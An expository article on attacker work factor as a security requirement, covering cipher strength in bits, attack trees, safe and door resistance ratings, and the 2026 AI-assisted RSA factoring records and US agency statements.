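# Attacker work factor and costed red-team estimates as security requirements

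## What it means to state security as the attacker's cost

The work factor of a protection is the effort an attacker needs to defeat it, measured in money, time, computation or expertise. Engineers have applied the idea to safes, ciphers, computer products and industrial plants, and more recently to companies that develop advanced AI. A buyer or regulator can make it a security requirement by naming an amount of effort and requiring the system's owner to show that nobody can get in with less. Enough effort will defeat almost any protection, so calling a system "secure" means little by itself. In *Attack Trees* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that the word has no meaning without answers to "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

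An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for turning a software flaw into unauthorised access. A zero-day is a flaw that is unknown to the vendor and has no fix, so an exploit for it works even on a fully updated machine. In a penetration test, specialists look for usable flaws in an agreed set of systems. A red team usually has a wider brief. It attacks as a real adversary would, with the owner's permission, and may deceive staff or enter buildings as well as break into computers. Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise that copies the known methods of a particular attacker, such as one country's intelligence service. AI developers often need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

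### From ciphers to computer systems

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949 in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which Diffie (2015) traces to a confidential report of 1945. The paper separated theoretical secrecy, where the enemy has unlimited time and manpower, from practical secrecy, where labour is scarce. For practical secrecy, Shannon defined a "work characteristic", W(N), as the average work, in man-hours for instance, of finding the key from N letters of intercepted text. The average runs over all messages and keys, weighted by their probabilities. W(N) falls as the enemy collects more text and levels off once extra text no longer helps. A good cipher keeps W(N) high for as many letters as the owner expects to send under one key, so that the enemy never finds the key or finds it only after the information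 is stale.

On this account, the designer must maximise the minimum work over every possible method of attack, not just the standard ones. Shannon's example shows how much the work can differ between methods. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and a machine that tried a million of them per second would need trillions of years. Yet counting letter frequencies in a 200-letter message cuts the number of candidate keys by a factor of about a trillion, because common letters stay common under the substitution. If every test could halve the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough to find the right one.

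Shannon proposed designing ciphers so that breaking one would also require solving some problem known to be laborious, which would give "a lower bound of sorts" on the attacker's work. Cryptographers now state this work in bits. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *security strength* in bits that reflect the number of operations a break requires.

Paul Baran (1964) applied this thinking to a whole communications network in *On Distributed Communications*, a memorandum for the US research institute RAND. He assumed that spies would be working inside the protected system, and aimed to raise "the price of espied information to an excessive level".

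The term "work factor" entered the standard teaching of computer security in 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles and added two from physical security, which they warned applied only imperfectly to computers. One of those two was the work factor, the principle of comparing the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing a guess at a terminal every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, so the password might be adequate. A large computer trying a million per second would need less than half a second.

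This arithmetic works for passwords, but Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it doesn't work for many other computer protections. Where a systematic attack is logically impossible, the attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or find a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. This was already a practical problem in 1975. Penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to see. For most real systems, then, people estimate the work factor from evidence.

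### The chance and the deadline

An estimate needs conditions. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defined the work factor as the effort or time a potential intruder can be expected to spend "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources". A figure in money needs two further specifications, a chance of success and a deadline. Attacker cost is the least spending that gives a stated chance of success within a stated time, over all routes into the system. In symbols:

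C(p, T) = min over r of c_r(p, T)

Here c_r(p, T) is the smallest budget that gives route r a probability of at least p of succeeding before time T. A route can be any plan, including one that tries several methods in turn.

Suppose a campaign of deceptive emails costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of capturing a usable login. If the attempts are independent, an attacker needs seven campaigns, or $140,000, for a slightly better than even chance of success, and 22 campaigns, or $440,000, for a 90% chance. (Attempts are rarely independent, because staff who notice one campaign will be warier of the next.) Each of the three amounts is a correct price for the same attack, so a reader can't interpret a report that gives only one of them without its probability.

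Deadlines work similarly. The typist facing 53 days of guessing could finish within a week by hiring seven colleagues and giving each a terminal. Shannon's remark about stale information is the same point from the defender's side. A plan for next month's product launch needs protection for a month, while copied model weights may stay useful for much longer.

An attacker can partly substitute money, time and expertise for one another. USENIX's *Cost of Attack*, a conference slide from 2000, states the general rule that an excess of one reduces the need for the others. The accompanying notes describe an outside auditor who got into a client's network through its modems and learned passwords on its servers, then set off alarms and ran out of time. Some skills, however, can't be bought at short notice at any price. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on threat modelling in a handbook for building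 secure servers, notes that dollar estimates usually assume an attacker who hires others for each task. If the attacker is a skilled intruder himself, hours may be the better unit. A job that would cost an outsider $150,000 could take a specialist a few weeks of evenings.

### The cheapest route

Suppose an attacker can reach a company's most valuable file through a software exploit for $800,000, a burglary for $300,000, or bribery of an employee for $150,000. Each method has a 50% chance of success within six months. The work factor is $150,000, because a sensible attacker would choose bribery, the cheapest method.

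| Defender's change | Exploit | Bribe | Burglary | Work factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Doubles the cost of the exploit | $1,600,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Raises the cost of the bribe to $500,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Also raises the cost of burglary to $900,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |

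Doubling the cost of the exploit doesn't improve security, however much the company spent to do it, because bribery is still cheaper. Making bribery harder does help, but only until burglary becomes the cheapest option. If bribery becomes $350,000 more expensive, the attacker's minimum cost rises by only $150,000.

Schneier turned this reasoning into a procedure that uses an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. The analyst takes the cheapest of any alternative branches and adds the costs of steps that the attacker must complete together. The $300,000 burglary might consist of $50,000 to learn the guards' schedule and $250,000 for the crew. The analyst has to treat probabilities separately because they multiply. If those two steps are independent and each works half the time, the burglary works a quarter of the time. To succeed half the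 time overall, the burglar has to pay for about a 71% chance on each step.

Schneier gives the example of a safe whose owner would take a $20,000 bribe. Raising the bribe needed to $80,000 increases the cost of the whole attack only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten the owner for that amount. Schneier made the same point about PGP, an email encryption program. Its users worried in 1999 about whether to choose 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys, when an attacker could much more easily record their keystrokes.

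### Upper and lower bounds

The work factor is the cost of the cheapest of all routes of attack, including those the analyst has not thought of. If the listed prices are right, a forgotten route can only make the estimate too high.

A successful attack therefore puts an upper bound on the attacker's cost. If a red team steals the file for $150,000, the theft costs at most about $150,000. The team may have been lucky, so one success doesn't establish how often such an attack would work. A lower bound requires showing that no cheaper attack exists, which no single attack can do. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", hard to prove because the defender must have anticipated every possible threat.

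Markets offer one way to estimate both bounds. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. If a tester sells a working exploit for $40,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $40,000. For the lower bound, Schechter proposed that a developer offer a standing reward for every new flaw, repair each one, and continue until the reports stop. The developer could then claim that the cost to break is at least the reward. This claim assumes that the people able to find a flaw know of the offer and prefer it to anything else they could do with their time. It also applies only to what the reward covers, so in the three-route example, an unclaimed reward of $800,000 for an exploit is compatible with a work factor of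 $150,000.

### One victim or many

The price of an attack also depends on what the attacker already has. Total cost includes research, tools, staff, access and the operation itself. Marginal cost is the cost of one more attack for an attacker who already has the tools, staff and access, and it can be far lower. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, observed that the expertise or secret information behind an attack may be expensive, but that once somebody has packaged it, virtually anyone can launch the attack. Suppose a criminal group has already bought the $800,000 exploit to use against another company, and reusing it costs $30,000. The exploit is now the cheapest of the three routes, and the $150,000 figure overstates what this group must spend.

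The distinction upsets a common piece of reasoning, that a firm is safe if breaking in costs more than the thief could take from it. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled a thief who uses one unreported flaw in widely sold software to rob victim after victim. If all victims are alike, the flaw is worth

E = (s·L − c·F) / d

to the thief, where s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction, F the punishment in money terms, and d the chance that each use exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. With L = $50,000, s = 0.8, c = 0.02, F = $500,000 and d = 0.1, the flaw is worth $300,000. A thief would gladly pay $200,000 for it, although no single victim holds more than $50,000. Doubling d, for example because victims share what they learn about attacks, halves the value to $150,000 without making any one theft less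 likely to succeed.

The same formula separates attacker cost from the probability of being attacked, which also depends on expected gain and the risk of punishment. Shirey noted that an easily exploited flaw may be tolerable if attackers see little benefit in using it. A high cost deters only attackers who weigh it against a gain. Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, but explicitly did not assume this of terrorists. A state that wants a rival's model weights for strategic reasons may not care whether the theft would make money.

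### Requirements on outcomes and lists of controls

Most security rules list controls, such as encrypting the disks, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and checking the background of new staff. A requirement on outcomes instead specifies the result, for example that no outsider with less than $1 million to spend may have more than a one-in-ten chance of copying the file within a year.

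A buyer has good reason to prefer a required outcome to a list of controls. The company in the example could satisfy a long checklist of software controls and remain open to a $150,000 bribe. Lists can also misdirect effort. Schechter complained that competing vendors copied one another's security features until all claimed to have the most secure product, and that developers spent time on poorly tested additions instead of fixing what they had. A regulator benefits too, because the defender, who knows the system best, decides where the next dollar of protection will do the most good. The requirement can also name the attackers it is meant to stop, as RAND does when it sorts threats to AI developers into classes by resources such as people, budget and time.

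An outcome requirement is hard to verify, however. An inspector can see whether a disk is encrypted, but an outcome requirement is a claim about every route of attack, so proving it requires a lower bound on the attacker's cost. In *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary*, Bodeau and Graubart (2013) reviewed past attempts at such measurement for MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. They judged "red team work factor", a measure from laboratory and field experiments, too vague to allow good comparisons. A related "adversary work factor", from research for the US military's agency DARPA, was appealing in concept but had seen relatively little use. Results from different experiments were hard to combine, mainly because each assumed a different environment. A regulator who sets an outcome requirement would therefore have to specify the test as well as the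 threshold, including the attackers' budget, skills, starting access and time.

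## Safes and doors rated by how long they resist attack

Safe makers, insurers and testing laboratories have worked with specifications of an attacker's effort, stated mainly in minutes, for about a century. A safe earns its rating by holding out for a set time against skilled people using known tools. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing company, first tested a safe against burglary in 1923, according to *Burglary Ratings*, a guide by the retailer Safe and Vault Store. Its current standard is UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), which it reaffirmed in 2020. European laboratories use EN 1143-1 for safes and strongrooms, and a British standard, LPS 1175, covers doors and barriers.

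### Net working time

Each UL 687 class is named for the means of attack and the number of minutes the safe must resist it. TL stands for tool-resistant and TRTL for torch- and tool-resistant. Testers attack only the door and front face unless the name ends in X6, which means they attack all six sides, according to the standard's scope clause as reproduced in KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe*.

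| Class | Means of attack | Net working time |
|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools, drills, punches, hammers, pressure devices | 15 minutes |
| TL-30 | The same, plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws | 30 minutes |
| TRTL-30 | Tools or cutting torches | 30 minutes |

Two people attack the safe. They have the manufacturer's drawings and can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The safe fails if, within the time limit, they open the door or make a hole of six square inches (39 cm²) through the door or front face. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* gives this hole size.

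Net working time counts only the time a tool is on the safe, so it excludes the testers' pauses to rest or think about the next move. A burglar's pauses add to the time a break-in takes, and a burglar usually has no drawings. Safe and Vault Store's own locksmiths, who open safes lawfully for customers, often need one to eight hours. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, found the same gap in the ratings of US government containers. One rated at zero minutes against forced attack may still take an hour or longer to open in the field.

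A test can also lead to a better product. UL's *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019) describes a test attack on a cash machine's safe under a related standard. Two testers first studied the lock, hinges and door from the inside, because such burglaries are sometimes inside jobs. They then opened the safe in under 11 minutes, using sledgehammers and drills to dislodge some screws that held the locking device. The manufacturer had to redesign the safe.

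### Resistance units

European laboratories turn the attack into a score. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reprints the 2012 edition of EN 1143-1, which defines a safe's resistance value V, in resistance units (RU), as

V = c·Σt + ΣBV

Here Σt is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient of any tool used, and ΣBV is the sum of the tools' basic values. The coefficient runs from 5 to 15 RU per minute for safes, and up to 35 for strongrooms. It stands for the noise, smoke and fumes that might give a burglar away. The basic value is a fixed charge for the trouble of obtaining, carrying and operating a tool, including the knowledge needed to use it well. (Some computer security standards make that knowledge their main measure.)

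The laboratory tests for partial and complete access. Partial access means making a hole that lets through a block about 125 mm across. The hole has about three times the area of UL's and is roughly big enough for a hand and forearm, which is all a thief needs to take jewellery. Complete access means making a hole that lets through a block about 350 mm across, removing the door, or opening it at least 300 mm wide over most of its height.

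Suppose the testers use an electric breaker with a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, a chisel bit (basic value 4) and a long crowbar (7). They gain partial access after six working minutes:

V = 6 × 10 + 25 + 4 + 7 = 96 RU

On an undamaged part of the safe, the same kit gives complete access after 11 minutes, for a score of 146 RU. Grade III requires 80 RU for partial access and 120 RU for complete access, while grade IV requires 120 and 180. If no other attack scores lower, the safe is grade III.

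Safe grades run from 0 to X. The last column below gives the working time needed to reach each complete-access score with this kit.

| Grade | Partial access | Complete access | Minutes with the example kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 30 RU | 50 RU | 1.4 |
| III | 80 RU | 120 RU | 8.4 |
| V | 180 RU | 270 RU | 23.4 |
| VII | 400 RU | 600 RU | 56.4 |
| X | 900 RU | 1,350 RU | 131.4 |

Resistance units therefore depend on the tool as well as the time. A burglar using simple hand tools, with a coefficient of 5 and no basic value, would need 19.2 minutes to reach the 96 RU that the breaker reached in six. The formula gives more credit for resisting a minute of loud attack than a minute of quiet attack, which makes sense in a town centre. In an isolated warehouse, where nobody hears the breaker, the owner has six minutes of protection whatever the score.

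LPS 1175, a standard from the UK's Loss Prevention Certification Board, rates doors, shutters, fences and other barriers on tools and time separately. Each rating pairs a letter for the tool set with a number of minutes, so a C5 door resisted tool set C for five minutes. The letters run from A to H, with later letters for more powerful tools, and the times run from 1 to 20 minutes. A buyer can't easily rank a C10 door against a D5 door, but can use the minutes directly to plan a response.

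### Delay, detection and response

Fifteen or thirty minutes seems very little beside the trillions of years that designers of ciphers aim for. It can be enough because a burglar has to be physically present, and guards can come. Blaze explains that a safe trusted to resist drilling for 30 minutes is secure as long as nobody can drill unsupervised for longer than that. The condition is

D − A > G

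where D is the total time the attack takes, A is the time from its start until an alarm reaches the guards, and G is the time they then need to arrive. The delay that remains after detection must exceed the response time. Any delay before detection is wasted.

For example, a warehouse might have an outer door that resists for five minutes and a safe that resists for 30, so the total delay, D, is 35 minutes. The guards need 20 minutes to arrive.

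| What raises the alarm | Alarm time | Delay remaining | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the outer door | 0 minutes | 35 minutes | 15 minutes before the safe opens |
| Vibration sensor that reacts after 12 minutes of drilling | 17 minutes | 18 minutes | 2 minutes too late |
| Switch that reacts when the safe opens | 35 minutes | 0 minutes | 20 minutes too late |
| Nothing | Never | None | Never |

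Replacing the safe with a 60-minute model would protect the owner with the vibration sensor, because 48 minutes would then remain. It would not help the owner with the switch, who would benefit more from a door sensor.

A rated safe protects its contents only if someone interrupts the attack in time. A business that closes at six on Saturday evening and opens at eight on Monday morning gives a thief 38 hours. A safe rated for 30 minutes leaves the thief 37 and a half hours to spare, and UL's highest class of vault door, which resists for two hours, leaves 36.

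Alarms and guards also fail some of the time. If the sensor works in 90% of burglaries and the guards then arrive in time in 95% of cases, the thief still succeeds about one time in seven. Insurable values reflect a safe's dependence on an alarm. Safe and Vault Store's figures, compiled from conversations with insurers, put the limit for a TL-30 safe's contents at $375,000 with a burglar alarm and $195,000 without one.

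A thief's easiest route may then be to defeat the detectors before attacking the safe or vault itself. According to a University of Washington security blog, thieves who took about $100 million in diamonds and other valuables from a vault in Antwerp got past a combination lock, Doppler radar and infrared heat detectors. Once they had defeated the sensors, they no longer had to break in faster than someone could respond to an alarm.

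### When the minutes can be trusted

A time rating is dependable under five conditions:

- The testers know which tools burglars have.
- They are experts, and they have the drawings.
- They can destroy samples and attack again.
- The safe on the customer's floor stays the same as the safe in the laboratory.
- New methods of attack appear slowly.

The third condition holds less firmly than the word "tested" suggests. Under EN 1143-1, a laboratory may attack a free-standing safe only twice, once for each kind of access, unless some part looks weaker than the rest. UL's testers usually try two or three of more than fifty possible attacks. Both ratings rest on the team's judgement of where the weakest point is, and the European standard warns that results depend on the team's skill. So few trials are acceptable because engineers understand how steel and concrete respond to drills and torches,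 and a result on one safe carries over to the next from the same production line.

Blaze treats the rated minutes as guidelines for comparing safes. He also treats them as approximate lower bounds on a burglar's time, but only as long as no better tool or technique shortens the attack. They mean little as upper bounds, because real burglars almost never work in laboratory conditions.

Lock manipulation is a harder case because it bypasses the steel. Small manufacturing flaws in a mechanical combination lock let a practised person work out the combination from the feel of the dial. Blaze says this usually takes 30 to 60 minutes on the most common type, Group 2, which UL accepts on TL-15 safes. EN 1143-1 excludes this attack from its tool test and leaves locks to a separate standard. Manipulation is quiet, leaves no evidence, and can continue over several visits. A night cleaner with ten minutes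 alone each evening might finish within a week, and no single visit would last long enough for the response condition to matter. UL's Group 1 locks should resist expert manipulation for at least 20 hours, but Blaze found them rare on commercial safes, probably because they are more awkward to use.

Machines have made attacks on the dial cheaper. The news report *Robot cracks open safe live on Def Con's stage* describes a device that cost about $200 to build and opened a combination safe during a 45-minute conference session. Some attack methods have also been kept secret. In *Safecracking at the NSA*, Blaze reports that a classified journal of the US National Security Agency had described a simple and practical attack on safe combinations more than ten years before his own survey, and that he had been unaware of it. A rating based on methods commonly known in the trade may therefore overstate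 a safe's resistance to a state.

New cutting tools and explosives weaken a rating more gradually. The 2012 edition of EN 1143-1 added an optional test for cash-machine safes in which the laboratory detonates a mixture of acetylene and oxygen inside the safe and then attacks what remains. UL's vault standard excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning metal pipe fed with oxygen. Committees can usually revise a standard before a new method becomes common, but the revision doesn't strengthen safes already sold, so an owner has to read a rating together with its date and exclusions.

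An insider who knows the combination needs no working time. The testers have the drawings, so the tests allow for an insider's knowledge of the design, but they always start with a locked door. EN 1143-1 requires two locks from grade IV upward, so an owner can give the combinations to two different people, and a thief must then corrupt both. Time locks, which prevent opening outside set hours even with the right combination, would also help, but testers remove or disable them before the attack, so the grade doesn't reflect their benefit.

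### Conditions that software lacks

Software meets one of the five conditions better than safes do, because testers can attack a program thousands of times without using up a sample. But attackers can do the same with their own copy, where no alarm will detect them. They also write their own tools, which no laboratory can list in advance. The product changes with every update and with each owner's settings, and a newly discovered flaw can make an earlier test result worthless. Digital red teams also vary widely in what they try and how well they do it.

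Private practice matters most for the response condition. A burglar can rehearse at home on a safe of the same model, but still has to cut noisily through the victim's steel on the victim's premises. An intruder who has spent six months finding a software flaw may need only seconds on the victim's system. The six months add to the attacker's work but give the defender no time to respond.

Blaze wrote in 2004 that few weaknesses in physical security can be exploited as cheaply and repeatedly as those in computers. He found no measurements in information security that came close to those available for safes, and he doubted that anyone knew how to measure the security of a safe with an electronic lock.

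SecuRam's locks later confirmed that doubt. Researchers Mark Omo and James Rowley found that the company's digital locks store their codes in the keypad on the outside of the safe, according to the DEF CON abstract *Cash, Drugs, and Guns* (2025). Grunwald's *Safe locks from SecuRam* reported that the locks had been approved for use on money safes. Omo said that one of the pair's two methods needs no special hardware and seems to open almost any lock in SecuRam's ProLogic line, according to an article quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Electronic Safes*. A thief using that method can skip the 30 minutes of drilling on a safe fitted with such a lock.

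## Cryptographic strength in bits and its limits for whole systems

Ciphers have the most precise work factors in security, even though they are as digital as the electronic locks that nobody knew how to rate. A cipher is a published mathematical procedure, so researchers can attack the same one for decades, and each failed attack gives its users more reason to trust it. A cipher has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, where one operation is roughly the work of testing one key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the defender's.

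### From bits to years

NIST's key-management guideline, SP 800-57, rates different kinds of cryptography on this one scale. Symmetric ciphers such as AES use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, while RSA and elliptic-curve systems use a public key and a private key. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key.

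| Bits of security | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Time at 10¹⁸ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Two-key triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160–223 bits | 14 days |
| 112 | Three-key triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits | 160 million years |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits | 10¹³ years |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits | 2 × 10³² years |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

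The last column divides the number of possible keys by the guessing rate. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so at 10¹⁸ guesses a second an attacker needs 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try them all, which is about 10¹³ years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the attacker finds the right key halfway through, which reduces the work by one bit.

More money helps very little against searches this long. Bitcoin miners worldwide performed roughly 10²¹ hash computations a second in 2025, a thousand times the rate in the table, and at that speed the 128-bit search would still take ten billion years. A budget a million times larger makes up for only 20 bits of strength. If a criminal gang can't break a 128-bit cipher with the best known attack, a state can't break it with that attack either.

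The weak point in that argument is its reliance on the best known attack. Key length and bits of security differ in the table because some algorithms can be attacked faster than by trying every key. Three-key triple DES uses 168 key bits but rates only 112, because an attacker can encrypt a known message forwards, decrypt its ciphertext backwards, and look for a match in between. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, the best published general method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of 2²⁵⁶. A better method would immediately lower either figure, without any change to the algorithm.

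Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to factor large numbers than the known methods. Confidence in RSA comes from mathematicians' failure to find a fast method in about 350 years of studying the problem, as Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

### Forecasts that failed

In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public. It included a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10¹⁶). Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after about eight months of work with some 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers.

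Faster computers explain only part of the error. The inventors' own paper, which appeared in 1978, cited a newer algorithm by Richard Schroeppel that needs about

exp(√(ln N · ln ln N))

steps. At the paper's assumed rate of a million steps a second, this formula gives about 20,000 years for RSA-129. Choosing a better algorithm had cut the forecast by a factor of about two trillion within months. The team of 1994 put its effort at roughly 5,000 years of work for a machine executing a million instructions a second, so the 1978 formula was not far off.

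DES, the US government's encryption standard from 1977, had a 56-bit key that was short enough to find by trying possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could search all 2⁵⁶ keys in about 20 hours. Government standards officials disputed the estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities.

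DES still had a 56-bit key in 1998, but the price of an attack had fallen by a factor of 80 for an attacker willing to wait up to nine days instead of 20 hours. Per dollar, the 1998 machine tested only about seven times as many keys a second as Diffie and Hellman had projected for theirs. That is a small gain for 21 years of progress in chips, so their $20 million estimate was probably too low for 1977. They were still right about the danger, and anyone who had relied on the price to keep out everyone except governments was wrong.

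Forecasts have also overestimated progress in factoring. An international team factored a 768-bit RSA number in 2009. In its announcement, *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, the team extrapolated from earlier records and expected 1,024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade. By 2020 the public record had reached only 829 bits.

### The factoring records of 2026

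That record stood for six years and then was broken twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. The blog post *New RSA number factored* put the security of a key that size at 74 bits. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Lu and Weis both used AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors (GPUs). Weis's page, *RSA-896* (2026), lists the two factors, so anyone can check the result with one multiplication.

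| Year | Size of number | Reported work |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 768 bits | Under 2,000 core-years |
| 2020 | 829 bits | About 2,700 core-years |
| 2026 | 896 bits | About 30 GPU-years |

The 2020 figure comes from *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), which describes tens of thousands of machines working for a few months. The 2026 figure comes from Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), which adds that the run took ten days. That implies about 1,100 GPUs on average. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the computation would cost about $530,000. Weis used idle machines, so the marginal cost to their owner was far lower, perhaps little more than the electricity.

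These records involved no new mathematics. The main algorithm for factoring such numbers, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key needs about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or about 900 GPU-years. An organisation with 10,000 GPUs could finish in about a month if the software scaled well. Ivezic reported that Weis said 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates from the same algorithm that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to break than the September record, which would mean around a trillion GPU-years.

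The AI agents saved skilled labour, which bits do not measure. Porting factoring software to GPUs had been a job for specialists, but one researcher with an AI model could now do it. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, also improved the attacks themselves. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they cut the cost of forging 1,024-bit RSA signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure.

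### The US agencies' statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. In the text on the NSA's website, the agencies said American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still urged industry and government to upgrade quickly, because AI is developing fast and they expect criminals and hostile states to use it.

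The statement does not specify an algorithm, key length, company or attack cost. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that four days later, neither the government nor the AI companies had explained whether the discoveries crack a standard completely or only weaken it.

Cryptographers call a cipher broken when any attack takes less work than its stated strength implies, even if the attack is impractical. Attacks that reduced a 128-bit cipher to 100 bits or to 80 bits would both count as breaks, but at 10¹⁸ operations a second the first would take 40,000 years and the second two weeks.

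A separate NSA advisory issued the same day gave outsiders more information. It told owners of national security systems, which handle classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It asks them to look for several algorithms, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, and accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he also interpreted the phrase "immediate and widespread", suggesting that the attack may be barely practical, so few organisations could afford to run it. Bellovin agreed about the curves, and took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI systems had made no progress on factoring.

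This is informed guesswork. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that the NSA does not currently approve any of them for national security systems. The list may therefore partly repeat old policy.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies withheld their methods and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

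Anthropic had also published research on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, but the companies said the two sets of findings were unrelated. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that independent cryptographers judged that the lattice attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards.

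If the weaknesses have always existed, the affected systems were always easier to break than their published strength in bits implied, for anyone who knew the method. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. A figure in bits therefore describes the attack in the open literature that takes the least work, and a state with its own mathematicians may have one that takes less.

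The open literature may also grow more slowly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). If the pause lasts, the public will learn less about attacks that researchers in other countries may keep looking for.

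These errors are more serious for long-lived secrets, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a better method arrives. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, far longer than the 17 years that RSA-129 lasted.

### Why 128-bit parts do not make a 128-bit system

If every cipher in a company's computers has 128 bits of security, guessing a key takes up to 2¹²⁸ operations. That would cost more than the whole world could pay, so no sensible attacker will try it. The company's work factor then depends on where it stores the keys, which programs use them, and who can give those programs commands.

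A badly made key is the simplest case. If a program derives an AES-128 key from a password of eight random lowercase letters, the key has less than 38 bits of security, and a machine testing ten billion passwords a second would find it within 21 seconds.

An attacker often doesn't need the key. A developer can encrypt its model weights on disk, but the computers that run the model need the weights decrypted, so an intruder who controls those computers can copy them. Attackers can also get around encryption by exploiting human error, which causes most data breaches, according to IBM findings cited in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

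Mistakes in the software that runs the cipher can be just as damaging. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in April 2014 in OpenSSL, which Soghoian describes as the most popular encryption library at the time. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short text and its length, and asking for the text back. Vulnerable versions didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or the server's private key.

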